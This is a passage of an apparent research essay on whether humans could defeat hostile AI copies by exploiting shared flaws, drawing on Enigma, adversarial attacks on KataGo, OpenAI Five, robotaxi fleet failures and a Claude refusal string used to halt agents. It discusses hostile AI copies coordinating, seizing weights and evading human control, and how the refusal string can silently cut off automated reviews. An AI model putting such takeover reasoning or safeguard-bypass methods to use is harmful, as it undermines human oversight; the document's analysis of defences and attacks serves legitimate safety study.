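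The Allies had more reason to use their access to Enigma at once. Rerouting a convoy seldom gave the secret away, and a routine change of codebook could end their access whether they used it or not. Stealth also depended on how they used it, since attacking a refuelling group was much more revealing than rerouting a convoy. Knowles took greater risks later in the war partly because he expected what the model calls persistence to fall. Germany was developing faster submarines and a radio that could send a whole message in about ten seconds, which would have made transmissions harder to intercept.

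### Saving a flaw for use against AI copies

Axelrod and Iliev's rule also applies to people who have found a flaw in a hostile population of copies, although they did not write about AI. Stealth would probably be much lower than it was with Enigma. Codebreakers can read an intercepted message without touching the sender's machine, whereas an adversarial input has to reach the copy it is meant to affect. If the copy or the software running it keeps a record of what it read, the other copies can examine that record. They could warn one another within seconds and block the input everywhere.

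Axelrod and Iliev argue that a few events in international affairs matter far more than the rest. They represent this by replacing the numbers on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these stakes and *w* = 0.9, the rule gives the following results.

| Effect of using the flaw | *P* | *S* | *V* | Use it when stakes exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom reveals it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| Often reveals it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
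| Always reveals it | 0.8 | 0 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| Always reveals it, but it would soon disappear anyway | 0.2 | 0 | 10.7 | 1.9 |

If the copies are certain to block the flaw after its first use, the people who know about it should wait for stakes of 16 or 32 before using it. They should also try to reach as many copies as possible that first time, because a small attack would alert the rest.

The last row reverses this advice. Axelrod and Iliev had reason to think that software flaws could last, because other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the vulnerabilities found in two web browsers over three years. Copies that constantly search for their own weaknesses might find them much sooner. If they had a 5% chance each day of finding and fixing a particular flaw, the flaw would have only a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. People who saved it for a decisive moment would probably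 lose it before then. Its usefulness therefore depends on who finds it first and how fast the copies can repair it.

The discount factor *w* should also include the risk that, if the copies are gaining power, humans may be unable to use the flaw later even if it still works. Lowering *w* from 0.9 to 0.5 in the third row reduces the cost of revealing the flaw from 11.1 to 4.7. The model also assumes that the stakes in one period do not depend on those in the period before, which would be unrealistic in a fast-moving conflict.

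### Misleading and disabling

An input that makes a copy stop is hard to hide from copies that were expecting its work. One that makes a copy believe something false, or do its task slightly wrong, may go unnoticed for a long time. Two cyberattacks that Axelrod and Iliev examined differed in a similar way. In 2012 an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, escaped detection for 17 months. It made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts and kept the control panel from showing the change.

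Stuxnet disabled only about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed the programme by six months. Attackers often have to do less damage to stay hidden, but they can then repeat the attack. In the table, a flaw is worth 29.4 if using it seldom reveals it and 15.4 if using it always does. The two would be equally valuable if each use of the first gained a little over half as much as each use of the second.

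Uniformity may help hide a misleading input. A second copy can check the first for errors, but because it has the same weights, it may make the same mistake and confirm it. Fast communication between copies would expose an attack that shuts some of them down, but in this case it would spread the false belief. An outside check, such as a different model or a physical measurement, would be more likely to reveal the error.

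Deception is useful only if its users can act on it. Decrypts let the Allies steer convoys away from U-boats, but according to Hinsley, by March 1943 there were too many U-boats for evasion to work. The Allies drove the U-boats from the North Atlantic that May with stronger escorts, aircraft and better radar, and decrypts helped them decide where to send these forces. Humans who could mislead hostile copies would likewise need a way to exploit the error, such as seizing a data centre while the copies believed it was safe.

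## Go and Dota programs beaten by repeatable tricks

Shared flaws in AI systems help humans only if people can find weaknesses in systems that outperform them, and the board game Go offers the clearest test of whether they can. Go programs overtook the best professionals in 2016 and 2017. Researchers later found a trick that beat the strongest freely available program in almost every game, and a person could learn it and win without a computer's help.

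### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

KataGo is an open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. KataGo also searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It concentrates on moves the network rates highly and usually plays the move it has explored most. The amount of search is measured in visits, which are roughly the number of positions examined per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that KataGo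 was comparable to a top-100 European player without search and much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

KataGo learned by self-play, which means playing games against itself. Training adjusted its network's weights so that the network would better predict the winner and the moves that the search favoured. If one side can exploit a mistake, the other side loses, so training should gradually remove the mistakes that KataGo can find in its own play. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so there was some reason to hope that a program trained this way would have no serious weaknesses.

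### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues used a similar training method to attack KataGo. They trained a much smaller program, the adversary, on games against a copy of KataGo whose weights were frozen. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would answer each move. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo playing without search. As the adversary improved, they matched it against stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

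The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in succession. It secured one corner and left stones scattered in areas that KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so the win can look like a technicality, but KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play.

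This pass attack won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

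Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then captures the ring, which decides the game. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the stones inside first, as an amateur would. But for most of the game, it typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, and its estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

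The new adversary beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, and the patched version in 95.7%. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. The weakness probably persists because search relies on the same network to evaluate each future position, so the network can repeat its mistake about the ring.

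The adversary was bad at Go, even though it beat KataGo, which beats the best players in the world. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, records that Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat the adversary by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another.

### A trick that people could learn

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games, then carried out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, an online Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available there, which ran a customised KataGo. In the other game Pelrine also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. According to *Human games*, a top human player with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

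The attack also worked on programs with different weights, though the adversary carried it out badly against them, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in six of nine games at 4,096 visits, and again at 100,000 visits. Other people reproduced the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, which is not open source.

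David Wu, who created KataGo, checked test positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged ring-shaped groups, much as KataGo did. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it often predicted the other programs' moves wrongly. Pelrine, however, understood the general idea and could adapt. An attack that rarely works on a new model may need only some adjustment, so a low success rate is weak evidence that the model lacks the flaw.

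### KataGo's repairs

In December 2022 Wu began including positions with ring-shaped groups in KataGo's training. At first 0.08% of self-play games started from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. The new training worked well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the researchers' website, reports that the KataGo network released in May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even when KataGo played without search.

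Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions with another cyclic adversary, which won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, also at 4,096 visits.

They also found the gift attack, which does not involve a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, but KataGo gives up the two stones anyway.

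In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The table gives their figures for each version. The computing figure for each attacker includes the computing used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of KataGo's |
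|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repairs | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, before the repairs | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

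(Wang and colleagues put the first attacker's share at 14%, because they had a lower estimate of what KataGo's training cost.)

At 4,096 visits, the attackers won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of games. The 56% figure comes from games in which KataGo searched 16 times as much, so it does not show that the last repair helped. The rise from 47% to 75% does not prove that KataGo became more vulnerable, since each adversary trained differently and for a different length of time. But about 17 months of training on ring-shaped groups had not removed the flaw.

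### Nine rounds and a new architecture

Wu had to balance resistance to attacks against ordinary playing strength, while Tseng and colleagues gave priority to resistance. They started from the June 2022 network and trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this process for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary when it used at least 16 visits.

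The ninth adversary, trained against the final version, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, using 26% as much computing as the defender. The researchers also trained an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the defender's computing, but *Iterated adversarial training* reports that its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made new attacks harder to find, at least when KataGo searched deeply. They also seem to have weakened its ordinary play, because the June 2022 network beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

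Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any one known attack takes little computing, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. AI copies could remove their own flaws the same way, and most of the computing would go into finding attacks.

The last repair changed the network's architecture. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

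The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In this case the attackers used 467% as much computing as the defenders, but only because they had given the transformer so little training. Most of that computing had gone into the original adversary. The further training took about 70% as much computing as training the transformer.

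### Why the flaw keeps returning

Wu's first explanation was the network's convolutional design. To count a group's liberties, such a network must pass partial counts from stone to stone, layer by layer. This works for a group that branches like a tree. On a ring, the counts can travel around and include the same liberties two or three times, so the network overestimates the group's safety. In many positions, the misjudgement disappeared when Wu edited the board to break the ring, even when the stones inside stayed surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the design, together with a shortage of examples, explained the flaw. He thought such large rings probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of games.

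The transformer's losses are evidence against the first half of this explanation but not the second. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. If both sides evaluate rings as safe, neither will try to capture one, and neither side loses a game because of the mistake. Self-play removes the flaws that KataGo can exploit when playing itself, so the remaining flaws are ones that only a different kind of opponent would expose.

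This does not explain why the flaw survived training that did include rings. KataGo's developer attributes its survival to the number of different situations a ring can produce. The ring may be large or small, and solidly or loosely connected. The stones inside may be safe, doomed or undecided, and each group may have many or few liberties. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 cases, and KataGo does not generalise well from one case to another. An adversary needs to find only one case that KataGo gets wrong. On this view, each new adversary found one of many existing weaknesses.

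The developer thinks the gift attack exploits a different kind of mistake. The same arrangement of stones is common in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the rule against repetition rarely matters. The network seems to have learned to ignore the rule in that arrangement. Search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring, because the consequences appear within two or three moves.

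### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has improved considerably since Tseng and colleagues tested it. In April 2026, the KataGo project announced a very strong new large network on its website. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo has since released transformer networks too. Their design alone is unlikely to protect them, given what happened to the earlier transformer, but they may have had much more training on ring-shaped groups. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still includes these groups among the things Go programs handle badly. Nobody appears to have published a test of the newer networks against freshly trained adversaries, so it is unclear how vulnerable they are.

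In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played three games against KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms, so Shin received a two-stone handicap and more time. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

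Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. The Korean journalist 천 (2026) reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* that he won the third by 11.5. He does not seem to have used the cyclic attack. In the second game he chose an opening that quickly settled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and then protected his lead.

The match gives some idea of how much a known flaw can help a human player. Playing normally, the best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage to win two games out of three. Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, could give an older version of KataGo a nine-stone advantage and still win.

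### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five was an AI system that controlled a whole team, with a copy of the same network playing each character. It learned by playing about four-fifths of its games against itself and the rest against older versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it online for four days.

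OpenAI reported that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the system, and that 29 teams won a total of 42, so the system lost about 0.6% of its games. At least 16 of the 29 teams won only once, since there were just 13 wins beyond each team's first. Some teams won more than once, but the totals are not enough to tell whether they had a trick that would have kept working or were simply very good.

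OpenAI Five's low number of losses is not strong evidence that it had no such flaw. The teams played little more than two games each on average, so they had few chances to experiment, and they had no copy of the system to practise on. KataGo could have seemed just as secure before 2022. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its first two flaws in that time.

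### What the attackers had

The attackers in the Go experiments could run KataGo's network on any position, as often as they liked. People could do this with a hostile AI only if they had its weights or could use one of its copies without alerting the others. The developer would presumably have kept the weights, but the AI might try to delete or seize them. The success of the cyclic attack against FineArt suggests that people could sometimes practise on a similar model instead.

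The attackers also needed an AI to find the flaw. In the online discussion where Wu set out his theory, one commenter objected that humans had merely carried out a strategy that a program found using a great deal of computing power. Another replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Who gets the credit doesn't matter to the argument from shared flaws, but people would need an AI willing to help them and enough hardware to train it.

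That could take a lot of computing. By Karnofsky's figures, an attack that used 10% as much computing as training the model would use enough to run about 30 million copies for a year. At 0.13%, the pass attack's share, it would use enough to run about 400,000. Nobody knows whether either percentage would apply to such a system, but if the hostile copies controlled most of the world's chips, even the smaller amount might be hard to obtain.

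KataGo was also an unusually easy target because its weights did not change during play and it did not remember earlier games. The bot on KGS lost to the same person in the same way 14 times. AI copies could warn one another after the first loss. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind, which update a system while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

Finally, the rules of Go guarantee that the program receives every move its opponent makes, so Pelrine never had to work out how to deliver the attack, whereas people fighting hostile AI copies would have to.

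## Robotaxi fleets that failed together

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, work on public streets, where anyone can put something in their way. The cars in a fleet run the same driving software and usually depend on the same company's servers and staff. In four episodes since 2023, cars from one fleet failed in the same way, sometimes by the hundred. The episodes are not equally good evidence for the argument from shared flaws, because in some of them the weakness lay in a service that all the cars relied on rather than in their driving software.

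### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, later filed an account of how the outage affected its fleet with California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

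The cars could handle a dark traffic light, which their software treats as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for a reply. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

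Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At around 3 p.m. Waymo started to recall some of them because the blackout had also cut the power at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

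The remote staff could not keep up because the requests no longer came at scattered times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. Suppose that all 70 are on duty and that each reply takes 30 seconds, so that they can answer 140 requests a minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, the staff receive 50 requests a minute and have time to spare. If 829 of the cars then start asking every five minutes, the total rises above 200 a minute. The backlog grows by more than 60 a minute at first, until so many cars are waiting that few are left to ask. (The reply time and the request rates are invented, but any figures would show a similar threshold.)

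Testing one car would not have revealed this problem, because a single car at a dark intersection would have received its answer promptly. Waiting for a reply became harmful only when hundreds of cars did it at once. In this respect a large population is more vulnerable than a small one, unless the service it depends on grows too.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes and seemed to require outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The stops involved 829 cars, an average of nearly two stops each, so KQED's account of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis" appears to count each stop as a separate car. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. A company spokesman told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve a car in 62 cases. Emergency workers moved two cars.

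The failure also affected people who had nothing to do with the cars. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed answers on that line too. California law now requires such companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

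Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened if thousands of robotaxis had blocked the roads during an earthquake.

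Waymo's figures mostly support him, since the cars crossed thousands of dark intersections successfully. But the software in every car was designed to send a request and then wait, so the staff were not solely at fault. Waymo has since addressed both problems. It now alerts its managers when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information so they send fewer requests.

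### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said the failure had affected at least 100 cars. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city at the end of 2024, so most of the fleet may have kept running, but nobody has published an exact count.

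Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic and called the police. In Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a man whose car stopped on an elevated ring road said that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours and that customer service did not answer his calls. After half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars, though the police reported no injuries.

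The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites industry analysts who suspected either a software fault or a loss of communication with Baidu's servers. Either could have triggered a "safe stop", in which a car halts because it cannot continue normally. No official finding about the cause seems to have followed.

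A central problem probably stopped all the cars at once, such as a network failure or a faulty message from a server. The cars were on different roads and in different traffic, so more than 100 of them are unlikely to have made separate driving mistakes on the same evening. The recorded voice suggests a network failure, but this is weak evidence because the message was automatic and sent out during the confusion. If the network did fail, the cars stopped together because they shared both the connection and the instruction to stop without it, whereas a car designed to finish its journey offline would have carried on.

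A few weeks after Baidu's outage, China stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without human help within a limited area. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and other agencies also told local governments to carry out stricter safety reviews. Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) explains that companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities. The pause also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, although their cars had not failed. By August the authorities had proposed road-safety legislation that sets out the responsibilities of self-driving vehicle manufacturers, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

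### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, had the opposite problem of moving when they should have stayed still. In the autumn of 2025, they repeatedly drove past school buses that were flashing their red lights or had their stop signs out. Drivers in Texas must stop for such a bus and wait until it turns off the lights and folds in the sign.

Waymo traced this to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo said the two did not work well together. The report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how a car would stop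 or slow down for a school bus, calculate that it was in the way, and drive on to clear the road.

The earliest case Waymo knows of was on 22 September. In October its engineers found the cause, and NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

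The Austin school district had meanwhile been collecting evidence from cameras on its buses. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that the software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travel to and from school.

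These five violations do not prove that the repair failed. Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

On 5 December Waymo said it would issue a recall, and it filed the report five days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its recent updates were sufficient and refused to suspend service around the schools. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. Waymo owned them all and had already repaired them with its November update, so the recall only put that update on record.

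Also in early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a test. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24, an increase of five in almost eight weeks. That is about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before. The rate may have fallen by less than this suggests, because the schools were closed for part of that time.

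One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

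The car stopped correctly, then drove on after acting on a wrong answer. The November repair was meant to keep cars from moving off when their software judged that they were blocking a bus, so even a perfect repair might not have prevented this. Waymo's recall report offers some support for this reading, since the last citation it linked to the original defect dates from 14 November, before every car had the repair. But Waymo decided which citations to link to the defect, and investigators have not published the causes of the other violations.

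The federal government returned to the matter in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the number of incidents is not public. Most of the 24 violations that Austin had counted by January happened before Waymo finished the update, so NHTSA's total presumably includes later incidents or incidents in other cities.

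Waymo replied that it has received no citations involving school buses since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If so, the problem may have ended within about four months of the update. However, some violations may have gone uncited, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was inadequate, but every car had the update by 17 November and cars were still passing school buses in January. Similarly, KataGo's developer trained it on ring-shaped groups, which stopped one adversary, but the next one still won. In both cases, recognising the failure was easier than identifying every situation that could cause it.

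The Austin case also shows that a flaw can appear rarely even when every car has it. All 3,067 cars had the defective software, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to it over about seven weeks. The flaw appeared only when a car met a stopped school bus and then misjudged its own position. People trying to exploit a flaw like this would have to find out what triggered it and create those conditions repeatedly.

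### The traffic-cone protests

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could disable an empty driverless car whenever they liked by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The protesters belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns against cars. State regulators were about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, could run paid robotaxi services throughout the city at all hours, and the group opposed the expansion.

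The protesters posted videos of this in July and encouraged others to do the same. The method worked on both companies' cars. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would report interference with its vehicles to the police. In August the regulators approved the expansion anyway. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?*, which describes more recent opposition to Waymo, still mentions Safe Street Rebel's efforts to disable parked cars.

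A car with a cone on its bonnet probably stays still because its sensors detect an object where there should not be one, and its software cannot establish that it is safe to move. The cone is therefore an adversarial input, although nobody needed a computer to find it. The protesters had no access to the software and no car of their own to practise on, whereas the researchers who first beat KataGo had trained a program against a copy of its network. This is probably the clearest case of people exploiting a weakness shared by a whole fleet without any technical skill.

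It also worked on both Cruise and Waymo cars, even though the companies had developed their software separately, because both had designed their cars to stay still when something was wrong. Like the students who wrote missile programs for Knight and Leveson, the two teams had worked on the same problem and arrived at the same weakness, but here the weakness came from a precaution that both companies had good reason to take.

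It is not clear whether anyone ever fixed this weakness. Cruise lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California that October, after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. Waymo does not appear to have announced a fix. A complete fix would be difficult, because the object on the bonnet could be a child or a person who had just been hit, and software that ignored such objects would create a worse weakness. Waymo may have decided that an occasional stranded car is acceptable.

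All the cars had the same weakness, but somebody still had to walk up to each one and put a cone on it, and a passer-by could undo the effect by lifting the cone off. The power failure in San Francisco affected many cars at once, because it created the same difficulty at hundreds of intersections and all the requests for help went to the same staff.

### Stopping as a response to doubt

The robotaxi failures during the San Francisco blackout, and probably the Wuhan stoppage, had more to do with central services than with the driving model, so they are weaker evidence about flaws in model weights. Hostile AI systems would have good reason to avoid depending on a human help desk, but they might still depend on one another. If a million copies sent their difficult questions to a few specially trained ones, an event that made many copies need help at once could produce the same kind of queue.

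Robotaxis also stop by design. Koopman told Fortune that self-driving cars generally halt and request remote help when they can't determine what to do. For a car this is usually sensible, since a stopped vehicle tends to do less harm than one that keeps moving without a clear course of action. The blackout, the Wuhan failure and the cones all triggered this response, which is why their effects were so similar despite their different causes.

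A hostile AI copy might not stop when it received a puzzling input, as robotaxis have. It could ignore the input, try another approach or leave the task to a different copy. Developers may train AI agents to pause and consult people when in doubt, and that habit might survive in a system that later became hostile, but nobody could count on it. Copies that were determined to continue would therefore probably be harder to stop than robotaxis have been.

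Austin is the exception among the four cases, and in one respect the closest to a weakness shared by identical AI copies. The original defect was in the driving software of every car, and it made them do the wrong thing without any loss of power or network. But the cars kept carrying passengers all over the city and made a particular mistake only about once or twice a week. A flaw that small would be of little use to people who needed to defeat a whole population of AI copies.

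Waymo finally cleared its cars from San Francisco's streets during the blackout by ordering the whole fleet to pull over, which worked because the company controlled the cars. Such control is a far more reliable way to stop a population of copies than any flaw in these four episodes, but people facing hostile copies would probably have lost it already.

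## Text that makes AI agents stop

In early 2026, people with no control over AI agents running on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, could stop them by putting one phrase where the agents would read it. Researchers have also tried to stop or mislead harmful agents with other kinds of text, and have measured how often this works.

### The Claude refusal string

Software that uses Claude sends it text over the internet and receives the answer piece by piece. Programs called classifiers can cut the answer off if they detect material that breaks Anthropic's rules. Developers need to check that their software can handle this interruption, preferably without writing a forbidden request. By September 2025, Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* offered them a test phrase, a long string of characters that triggered a refusal.

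Reading the string once could disable an agent for a long time, because agent software often resends the earlier conversation to Claude with each new message, including the string. Anthropic warned developers that Claude would keep refusing until they removed or changed the text that triggered the refusal.

The string was a test feature of Anthropic's service, not a weakness in Claude's weights. The documentation listed refusals by the classifiers separately from refusals by the model itself. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, likewise wrote that the string was not a vulnerability in Claude, and attributed the risk to software that passed untrusted text to the model without checking it. The string would probably have had no effect on a stolen copy of the weights run without the classifiers.

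In January 2026 website owners began using the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a blog. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The method was unreliable because Claude often read an older, stored version of a page, and in Aphyr's tests the string worked only if the page marked it as computer code. One reader complained that publicity would lead someone to release a tool that removed the string.

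The string could also switch off a safeguard. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considered a company that uses Claude to automatically review documents or code. If a document contains the string, the review ends before any checks take place, and the record may look as if the review finished normally.

### An agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, the account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and it then confirmed it was an AI agent running on Claude. An editor announced that it was "time to test the claude killswitch" and posted the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages. The agent fell silent, and another editor blocked the account.

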